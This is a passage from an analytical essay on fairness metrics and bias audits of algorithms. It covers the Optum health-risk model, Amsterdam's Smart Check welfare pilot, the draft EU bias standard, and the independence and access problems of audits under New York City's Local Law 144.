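Each model does better on its own target, cost or illness, so its developers could call it the more accurate one. Choosing the illness model over the cost model nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those who get priority. Doctors who reviewed the cost model's scores corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

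Cost was a plausible target because the programmes exist partly to save money, and the most expensive patients might benefit most from better-organised care. An insurer that openly wanted to reduce spending might choose cost deliberately. Patients could then object to that purpose, and measuring how accurately the model predicts cost would not resolve the disagreement.

When the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. In an experiment, the company and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers described wider use of the improvement as a goal. The manufacturer already had the data to find the problem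 earlier, but its usual accuracy measure gave it no reason to look.

The company's public response was more defensive. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that, within days of the study's publication, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, to show that there was no problem or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that UnitedHealth thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true but did not answer the complaint of racial bias. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", because doctors' expertise and other data also informed enrolment. The hospital's enrolment figures suggest that doctors'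 expertise made little difference to the racial gap.

That December, two US senators asked federal agencies and the five leading health insurers what they were doing about such bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped manufacturers would run basic audits before using their products on patients. For this product, such an audit would have helped only if it had used a measure other than the manufacturer's own target.

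### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The health care model's makers do not seem to have examined their target closely. Amsterdam took much more care with Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications, so Smart Check is a better test of what the tools can do.

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefits fraud had led the government to wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents, a scandal that brought down the cabinet in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city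 wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check's developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that is interpretable by design. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's total assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as obvious stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte reviewed and approved the project.

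The target was a weaker part of the design. The model learned from the records of 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to treat that group as more suspicious.

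The people with most at stake objected to the project itself. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its feedback led the city to drop several variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued, and its elected councillors learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

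Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also questioned the purpose, asking why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such an algorithm would have had a different target and reflected a different view of what a welfare office should use its data for.

### Which group did the first model wrong?

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The figures below come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

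| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group that looks wronged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Both groups could therefore complain of unfairness and support the complaint with correct figures. The Dutch applicants could cite the false discovery rate, and the non-Dutch applicants could cite the other three figures.

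The metric also affects how large the bias looks. Lighthouse Reports writes that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected. This figure compares false positive shares, 17.68% and 13.70%, although the article calls some of the city's figures false positive "rates". Measured by actual false positive rates, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

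The metrics give conflicting results partly because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that city staff judged 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data to be worth investigating. If staff were too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the people counted as correctly flagged were false positives, and the error figures for that group are probably too low.

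The city chose to equalise false positive shares because needless investigations harm the people investigated, and officials wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions and too little on the model's effect on vulnerable groups. That justification is reasonable, but equal false positive shares do not mean equal treatment for honest applicants. With the base rates above and a false positive share of 15% in each group, the model would still wrongly flag 28% of the Dutch applicants whose papers were in order and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. An honest non-Dutch applicant might well prefer the city to equalise false positive rates.

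### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If each investigation-worthy Western case counts 1.25 times and each non-Western one 0.83 times, both groups have a weighted total of 50 such cases. The remaining cases get the reverse weights, 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western. The weighted data then contains no link between nationality and suspicion that the model could learn through other inputs. These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

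The correction largely worked on test data. The model had been nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones, and afterwards the false positive shares for the two groups were almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had tried to correct only the biases related to nationality, and it had not looked at whether applicants had children. These results are somewhat uncertain because the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier figures.

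Officials then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to be investigated instead of fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation.

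A plausible explanation for the increase in investigations is that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for why the bias reversed, even though the model was designed to be easy to explain.

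Some of the gap between women and men may also have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% higher share among women would mean about 26 more wrongful flags, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 13 pilots. A longer trial could have given a firmer answer, but more applicants would have faced needless investigations.

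### Did the tools fail in Amsterdam?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot.

De Zwart thinks the city used every recommended tool and still carried on with a fundamentally bad idea. The record supports part of this criticism, because the reassuring bias test before the pilot encouraged officials to proceed and helped justify using the model on real people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team could continue because the reweighted model was fair.

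Others see a careful trial that worked as intended, because the city measured the harm and stopped before it spread further. Officials could not have done this without the metrics. Rotterdam and the French social security agency CNAF had no comparable evidence to act on. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

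The second interpretation better explains why the pilot ended, but the measurements alone did not determine that decision. De Koning and others saw the same results and wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have rightly criticised him. After the childcare benefits scandal, an elected politician had good reason to fear that criticism. He had the metrics as evidence, but he also had to defend the project before a council that could question him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also says that officials ended the project as political pressure mounted.

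The Participation Council had less influence on the final decision. Its objections changed the model's inputs in 2021 and 2022, but the city continued for another 20 months after the council asked it to stop. Groot Wassink's stated reason for stopping was the bias found in the pilot, not the council's argument about fundamental rights. If the pilot had shown no bias, that argument would have been just as strong, but officials would probably have continued.

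Stopping the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers. The city's earlier analysis found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back to this process was "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times. The published accounts disagree on whether humans also screened every application during the pilot, which makes it harder to compare the software with caseworkers.

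The public record on Smart Check also remains incomplete. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the system as out of use. The entry still includes the city's earlier claims about the model's fairness and accuracy but omits the pilot's results.

### The draft European standard

Amsterdam chose its own metric because no law specified which to use. The European Union's AI Act may not change this. It requires work on bias in high-risk systems, including those used for employment, credit and welfare, but leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Ombudsman, recognised organisations write such standards at the European Commission's request, and companies can use them to show they comply with EU law. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the ones for AI.

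One of them, prEN 18283, covers bias. Napolitano reports that the current draft acknowledges that developers cannot optimise every fairness metric at once. It leaves the choice to the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system. The provider must:

- identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights
- choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice
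- set the acceptable margins of error before testing
- record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation

Fixing the metric and margins in advance prevents a company from running every test and then reporting the most flattering result. The draft also puts the burden on the company to show that its system is acceptable.

But the choice of metric can still determine whether a model passes. If Amsterdam had submitted Smart Check's first model with a tolerance of five percentage points between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the model would have passed on false positive share, where the gap was four points. It would have narrowly failed on false discovery rate, with a gap of six, and failed badly on the false positive rate and the share of applicants flagged, each with a gap of about 18. The city could have sincerely justified choosing false positive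 share and passed with a model it considered too biased to use.

The draft requires tests of a system's data and outputs, but only recommends testing its real-world outcomes. In Amsterdam, the reweighted model looked much fairer in tests but failed on live applications. A provider could meet the mandatory requirements without discovering such a problem.

Only the provider and the authorities would see the bias profile. Applicants have some rights to information about automated decisions that affect them, but Napolitano notes that they have no right to know in advance which definition of fairness the provider chose, why, or how much bias it considers acceptable. A woman who was refused a loan could not easily argue that the lender's model used the wrong metric, because she would not know which one it used.

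The standard's official scope, published in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". This phrase omits the people the system makes decisions about, although the word "includes" leaves room for bias they would object to. The wording may still change. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any stakeholder in a member country can comment on draft standards during a public enquiry, even without belonging to a standards organisation. The enquiry for this draft opened in October 2026.

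### Who should choose instead?

Elected legislators have a strong claim to make these choices, since voters can remove them. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of Amsterdam's council, said that questions such as what bias is and what kinds of profiling are justified belong to politics or ethics and do not fit into a checklist. Her council never voted on these questions, because officials told it about Smart Check after years of work. A vote on the system's purpose before development began would have been practical and would have cost fairly little compared with the roughly €500,000 the city spent.

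However, legislators often avoid such detail. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), the law professors Davis and Schwemer examined four EU laws that govern AI and consider the legal meaning of "fairness" still unclear. Parliaments may also delegate the hard decisions. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory told Euronews (2025) that leaving public policy on AI to a private standards body was "deeply problematic". The group's report *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that the tech industry dominates the bodies that write the standards. The European Ombudsman was less critical in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision on a complaint from a non-governmental organisation. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving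 them, but she urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

A more detailed law would create other problems. One metric cannot suit every system, because a false positive in a health care programme gives somebody an extra nurse, while one in a welfare office sends an investigator to their home. Elected bodies can also choose harsh objectives. Amsterdam's spokesperson said that the national welfare system, for which Dutch legislators are responsible, creates distrust and obliges cities to punish people. Even a conscientious city council also has no say over the models that private banks use.

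Regulators could set different standards for lending, hiring and welfare, and revise them as evidence accumulates. They could also compare companies' bias profiles and notice if every vendor chose the metric that made its product look best. The French decision on Facebook's job adverts shows that a regulator can reject a company's chosen objective as well as its error rates.

So far, regulators have mostly reacted to other people's discoveries. The French and Dutch decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, and New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth only after researchers published their study. A regulator that prescribes a metric also makes a value choice it was not elected to make. Requiring it to consult publicly and publish its reasons would reduce this problem, and a legislature could still overrule the regulator.

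The third possibility is to let the people affected make the choice or share in it. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues that systems like Smart Check work only when people accept them. Affected people may also recognise problems that experts overlook. Anke van der Vliet, a Participation Council member, said her group had opposed the pilot partly because it might lead to discrimination.

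De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved the project, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Their fear was reasonable, given what had happened to other benefit claimants. A better objection is that affected people do not all have the same interests. Reweighting the model helped non-Western applicants but widened the gap for full-time parents, and a committee containing both might not have agreed on which metric to use. Fifteen members also cannot represent every future applicant. These difficulties matter more for choosing a metric than for deciding whether to use the software at all. Van der Vliet said that everyone on the council was against using it.

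Participation also takes time and knowledge. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the tech industry's power, argues that audits already place the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. Asking welfare recipients to assess false discovery rates without pay or independent advice would add to that burden. A city could pay participants and fund independent advice, but it would still need to decide what happens when the group says no. In Amsterdam, a refusal was not binding.

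Ragnedda and Ruiu propose to build these concerns into existing audits and impact assessments through a "power test". The test covers who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. The auditor would have to name the alternatives the organisation considered, including not automating, and explain why any stand-in such as cost represents the real goal. Affected communities would also have standing to influence a system's objectives before deployment.

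Europe has an opportunity to adopt parts of this. The AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for these checks. The Act encourages deployers to involve affected groups only "where appropriate". In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invites comments on the template questionnaire that deployers would complete. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest that the template could make participation mandatory for public systems with serious consequences.

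They also claim that their first question would have made it impossible to treat predicting health care cost instead of medical need as a minor modelling choice. This seems too optimistic. The manufacturer could have answered that cost data were reliable, that sicker patients usually cost more and that the whole industry predicted cost. An auditor who shared the industry's assumptions might have accepted this answer. Requiring the manufacturer to test its scores against a second measure, such as the number of chronic illnesses, would have been more likely to expose the bias. Amsterdam could have answered the same question well, with documents explaining its purpose and why it chose false positive share, but the Participation Council would still have had no power to stop the pilot.

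## Who controls the evaluation

Amsterdam tested Smart Check itself, using data and a metric it had chosen. The third premise in the case for the tools is that the party under evaluation does not control the evaluation. An organisation can have a great deal of control without altering any figures, by deciding what the auditor examines and whether there is an audit at all.

The best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. The city has enforced it since July 2023, and it covers tools that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. The auditor must be independent, but the companies being evaluated still make most of the decisions that shape an audit.

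| Decision | Who makes it in New York City |
|---|---|
| Whether the law covers a system | The employer |
| Which data the auditor uses | The employer and the vendor, within some limits |
| Who does the audit and who pays | The employer or the vendor |
| How closely the auditor can examine the system | Mostly the vendor |
| What the public sees | The employer, which posts a summary on its own website |

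A company that controls what an auditor tests can pass the audit while treating people unfairly in cases the auditor never sees.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars an employer from using an automated screening tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

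The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which the City of New York defines in its rules as:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 50 men and 42 women. The women's impact ratio is 42% divided by 50%, or 0.84. Auditors calculate such ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.

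US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a guideline that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The software in this example passes. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the federal employment regulator calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", and that it is not the legal test for discrimination. The ratio can also make a large difference look small. If a tool accepts 99% of men and 95% of women, the women's ratio is 0.96, although the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

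Many tools give each candidate a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants might still invite 15 men and 5 women, a ratio of 0.33.

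New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and in June 2023 guidance the city told employers that the law does not require them to act on a bad result. The city's rules include a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish those results and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though doing so might break other laws against discrimination.

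Illinois has taken nearly the opposite approach. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions there has been a civil rights violation if the effect is discriminatory. Connecticut borrowed parts of New York's law for rules that start in October 2027, but it requires employers to disclose their tools and does not require bias audits.

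New York's legislators expected that applicants could use published results to avoid employers that did poorly, and that employers would then press vendors for fairer products. This requires the results to be public and to describe the tool that the applicant will face.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for audits as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

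The researchers decline to conclude that the roughly 95% of these employers without a visible audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its software. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it chose not to publish or posted where nobody can find it. It may have sent its notices by email. *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools because of the law.

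Outsiders can count the employers that comply with the law but not those that don't, because they lack the information to tell whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The law covers software only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define this phrase narrowly. Software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could therefore score the same applicants with the same product, yet only the one that gives the score more weight would need an audit. Applicants cannot see those weights and have no formal way to challenge the employer's view of them.

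Interest groups lobbied heavily over this wording. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups repeatedly asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. Some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had commented, so they were not neutral, but the low number of audits is what critics of the condition had predicted.

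Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their results. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines for using an unaudited tool would be at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 might encourage one. The employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. Nearly all the ratios in the reports the students found were above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring software treats groups similarly, or that employers with low ratios did not publish them.

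### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a longer search between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. They could find audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers replaced old results with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers saved it. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023 to a report for 2024.

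Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while 96% of the ratios in the students' reports were above 0.8. These findings can be consistent because an audit contains many ratios. The example audit in the city's rules has 23, three of which equal 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would include at least one low ratio. Headlines about "most audits" and "most ratios" can therefore give opposite impressions of similar data.

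Missing information makes the ratios less reliable than they look. In 83% of the audits, the employer or vendor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Suppose the software that selected 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women also rejected 20 people whose sex nobody had recorded. If all 20 were women, the software selected 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.70. If ten were women and ten were men, the ratio stays at 0.84. It drops below 0.8 if at least 13 of the 20 were women.

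The city forbids auditors from guessing missing data on race or sex, for example from people's names. This prevents wrong guesses, but it means auditors depend on what employers choose to ask and what applicants choose to disclose.

A second weakness is that auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them select 50 men and 50 women each, and the tenth selects 50 men and 20 women. All ten can publish the pooled impact ratio of 0.94, although the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.40. Under the city's rules, an employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data to the pool but does not have to publish its own result. The pooled employers may also be hiring for quite different jobs.

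Gerchick and colleagues found signs that data from several employers had been pooled. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, and these reports seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Such pooling would be lawful, but a person applying to JetBlue could not tell how far the figures reflected JetBlue's own hiring.

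When there is too little data from actual use of the tool, an auditor may use test data, meaning data from any other source. The city has set no requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports relied on it, and in another 9% the researchers could not tell what kind of data the auditor used. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither result shows how the tool treats real people.

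Companies made confident claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditing firm said tools had "passed" even when the audit lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this firm failed a tool. It may have failed some, but clients would have had little reason to publish those results.

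### Auditors and their clients

The city's definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who helped build, sell or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The company being evaluated may still choose and pay the auditor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, and a vendor can commission an audit of its own product for its customers to use.

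In the second half of 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits. Several said they audited companies they already did business with. Some also sold advice on AI governance, and two interviewees found this more lucrative than the audits. Two others noted that US law prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had asked one of their own departments to do the audit, arguing that a separate department counted as independent.

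Some auditors defended closer ties with clients. One said that working with them on their data made a better audit possible, which is plausible because many companies had poor records. But a different firm could provide that help before the audit. An auditor who has spent months improving a client's system will find it awkward to report that the system is still biased.

The auditors' most common practical problem was getting data. The law places duties only on employers, while the vendor usually holds the records and can refuse to share them. One auditor called vendors "our only adversarial or third party". Others said confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. One described clients who were reluctant to provide data and opened their records fully only after early results indicated a problem. Several admitted that people in the field still inferred race or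 sex from names, despite the ban, and one recalled a client that had assumed half its applicants were women.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of this was, and some firms with published audits declined to take part. The accounts are still useful because most came from people who earn their living from the system and had little to gain from criticising it. Most of them supported the law's aims, and one compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

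### How New York City checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

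Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. They work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

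The city took the 32 companies' names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published audits. The potential violations therefore came from employers that had at least tried to comply. The review could not show how many other employers used covered tools and published nothing.

The department relied on complaints to find those employers, and it received only two about automated hiring tools during the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would have missed most violations, because applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software has screened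 them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The accepted changes should improve how the department handles the cases that reach it, but the ones it refused were the most likely to uncover employers that had wrongly exempted themselves.

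The department has since become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. But the actions WilmerHale describes mainly concern pricing, subscriptions and customer service, and a larger budget does not by itself mean more checks on hiring software.

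New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. It was still in committee in June. A portal would help applicants who already suspect a problem, but the employer would still be the first to decide whether its tool is covered. City government has a similar weakness. A separate state audit, covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), found that the city relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

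### Three levels of access

Even an independent auditor can find only what their access allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes access to a system's outputs, to its internal workings, and to related material such as training data and company documents. An auditor examining a hiring tool could draw different conclusions at each of these three levels.

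| Access | What the auditor does | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | Submits invented applications and records the results | Whether the result changes when only the applicant's sex or race changes, in the cases submitted |
| Inspecting the model | Examines its internal calculations or retrains a copy | Which information the model relies on, and how it might behave in cases nobody has submitted |
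| Seeing data and internal documents | Reads training records, design notes and the company's own test results | Why developers chose the target, where the data came from and what the company already knew |

An auditor can do a New York bias audit without any of the three. The audit requires only a list of past applicants with their sex, race and results, and someone other than the auditor usually supplies it.

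Casper and colleagues argue that querying alone is too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor can submit only a tiny share of all possible cases, and a harmful pattern may appear only in unusual ones. With access to the model's internals, she can search for such cases far more efficiently and sometimes trace a fault to its cause. Documents help her decide where to look. If a vendor's notes record that an early version scored older applicants poorly, the auditor can test for age bias first.

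Auditors can sometimes find bias without deeper access to the model. Obermeyer's team used patients' medical records to expose the bias in the health care product, and Karvonen and Marks found bias in language models just by querying them.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a more moderate position than Casper and colleagues. They argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, partly because querying protects trade secrets and personal data. They compare an audit to a hypothesis test and a court case, so whether an auditor needs more access depends on the claim and on who has to prove it. A regulator that must prove a vendor's tool discriminates needs enough access to find the evidence, while a vendor that must prove its tool is fair has a reason to open its records.

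Companies object that deeper access could expose valuable models or applicants' personal details. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the company's premises, or through a restricted connection that lets them test the model without copying it, and can be legally bound to confidentiality. These arrangements address most of the concern about theft. But they let the company manage the auditor's working conditions, so the terms of access need to come from a regulator or a contract that the company cannot change during the audit.

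An auditor with full access to a vendor's model still cannot see the cut-off each employer sets, so the auditor needs the employers' records as well.

### Technical safeguards

Researchers have proposed technical ways to reduce a company's control over an audit. Each addresses a particular weakness but still needs someone with authority to insist on it.

The simplest way to take control of the evaluation away from vendors is for auditors to hold their own test data. A city could assemble several thousand realistic applications, keep them secret and submit them to every hiring tool on the market. Vendors could not choose records that favor their products or prepare for the test, and the results for different products would be comparable. The city could also ask volunteers to state their race and sex, so that the test set would include demographic data. Employers would still choose their cut-offs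 and decide how much weight to give the scores. The city would also need to replace the applications regularly, because vendors would become familiar with them and they may stop resembling those of the people who actually apply.

Statistical bounds deal with missing data in audits of real applicants. Instead of ignoring people whose group is unknown, the auditor calculates the best and worst results they could produce. Gerchick and colleagues do this for one group at a time. Suppose that *n* known members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. The group's true selection rate must then satisfy:

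$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\leq\; \text{selection rate} \;\leq\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to this group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

The example audit in the city's rules shows how wide these bounds can be. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. With those people included, the ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. The extremes are unlikely because they assume that all 250 people belong to one group. But if Black applicants were as common among these 250 people as among the rest, there would be about 38 of them, and rejecting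 all 38 would lower the ratio to 0.77.

In the audits that reported how many applicants' groups were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. That share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest. The figures show how often audits that looked reassuring had not ruled out discrimination, but they don't show that the tools discriminate.

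Regulators could require employers to publish the lower limit next to the ordinary ratio. An employer that collected better data would then get a narrower range, so it would benefit from asking applicants about their race and sex. Reporting how many applicants of unknown race or sex the tool had selected would also narrow the range at no extra cost. The employer would still decide how to ask about race and sex, and which period the data cover.

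Cryptographic proofs address a different worry, that the model making decisions may not be the one the auditor tested. In principle, they work like this:

1. The company calculates a short code from the model's exact settings and publishes it. This is called a commitment, because the company cannot in practice find a second model with the same code.
2. The auditor tests the model that matches the code.
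3. When the company later makes a decision, it also produces a proof that the committed model calculated this output from this input.
4. The applicant or a regulator checks the proof, which reveals nothing about the model's settings.

The last step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without disclosing the information behind it. Kroll and colleagues proposed similar methods in 2017 to show that an organisation had applied the same announced rule to everyone. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training, so that a company could also prove that its model was trained on a particular dataset. Producing these proofs takes much more computing than running the model, so they are easier to apply to a small credit model than to a large language model.

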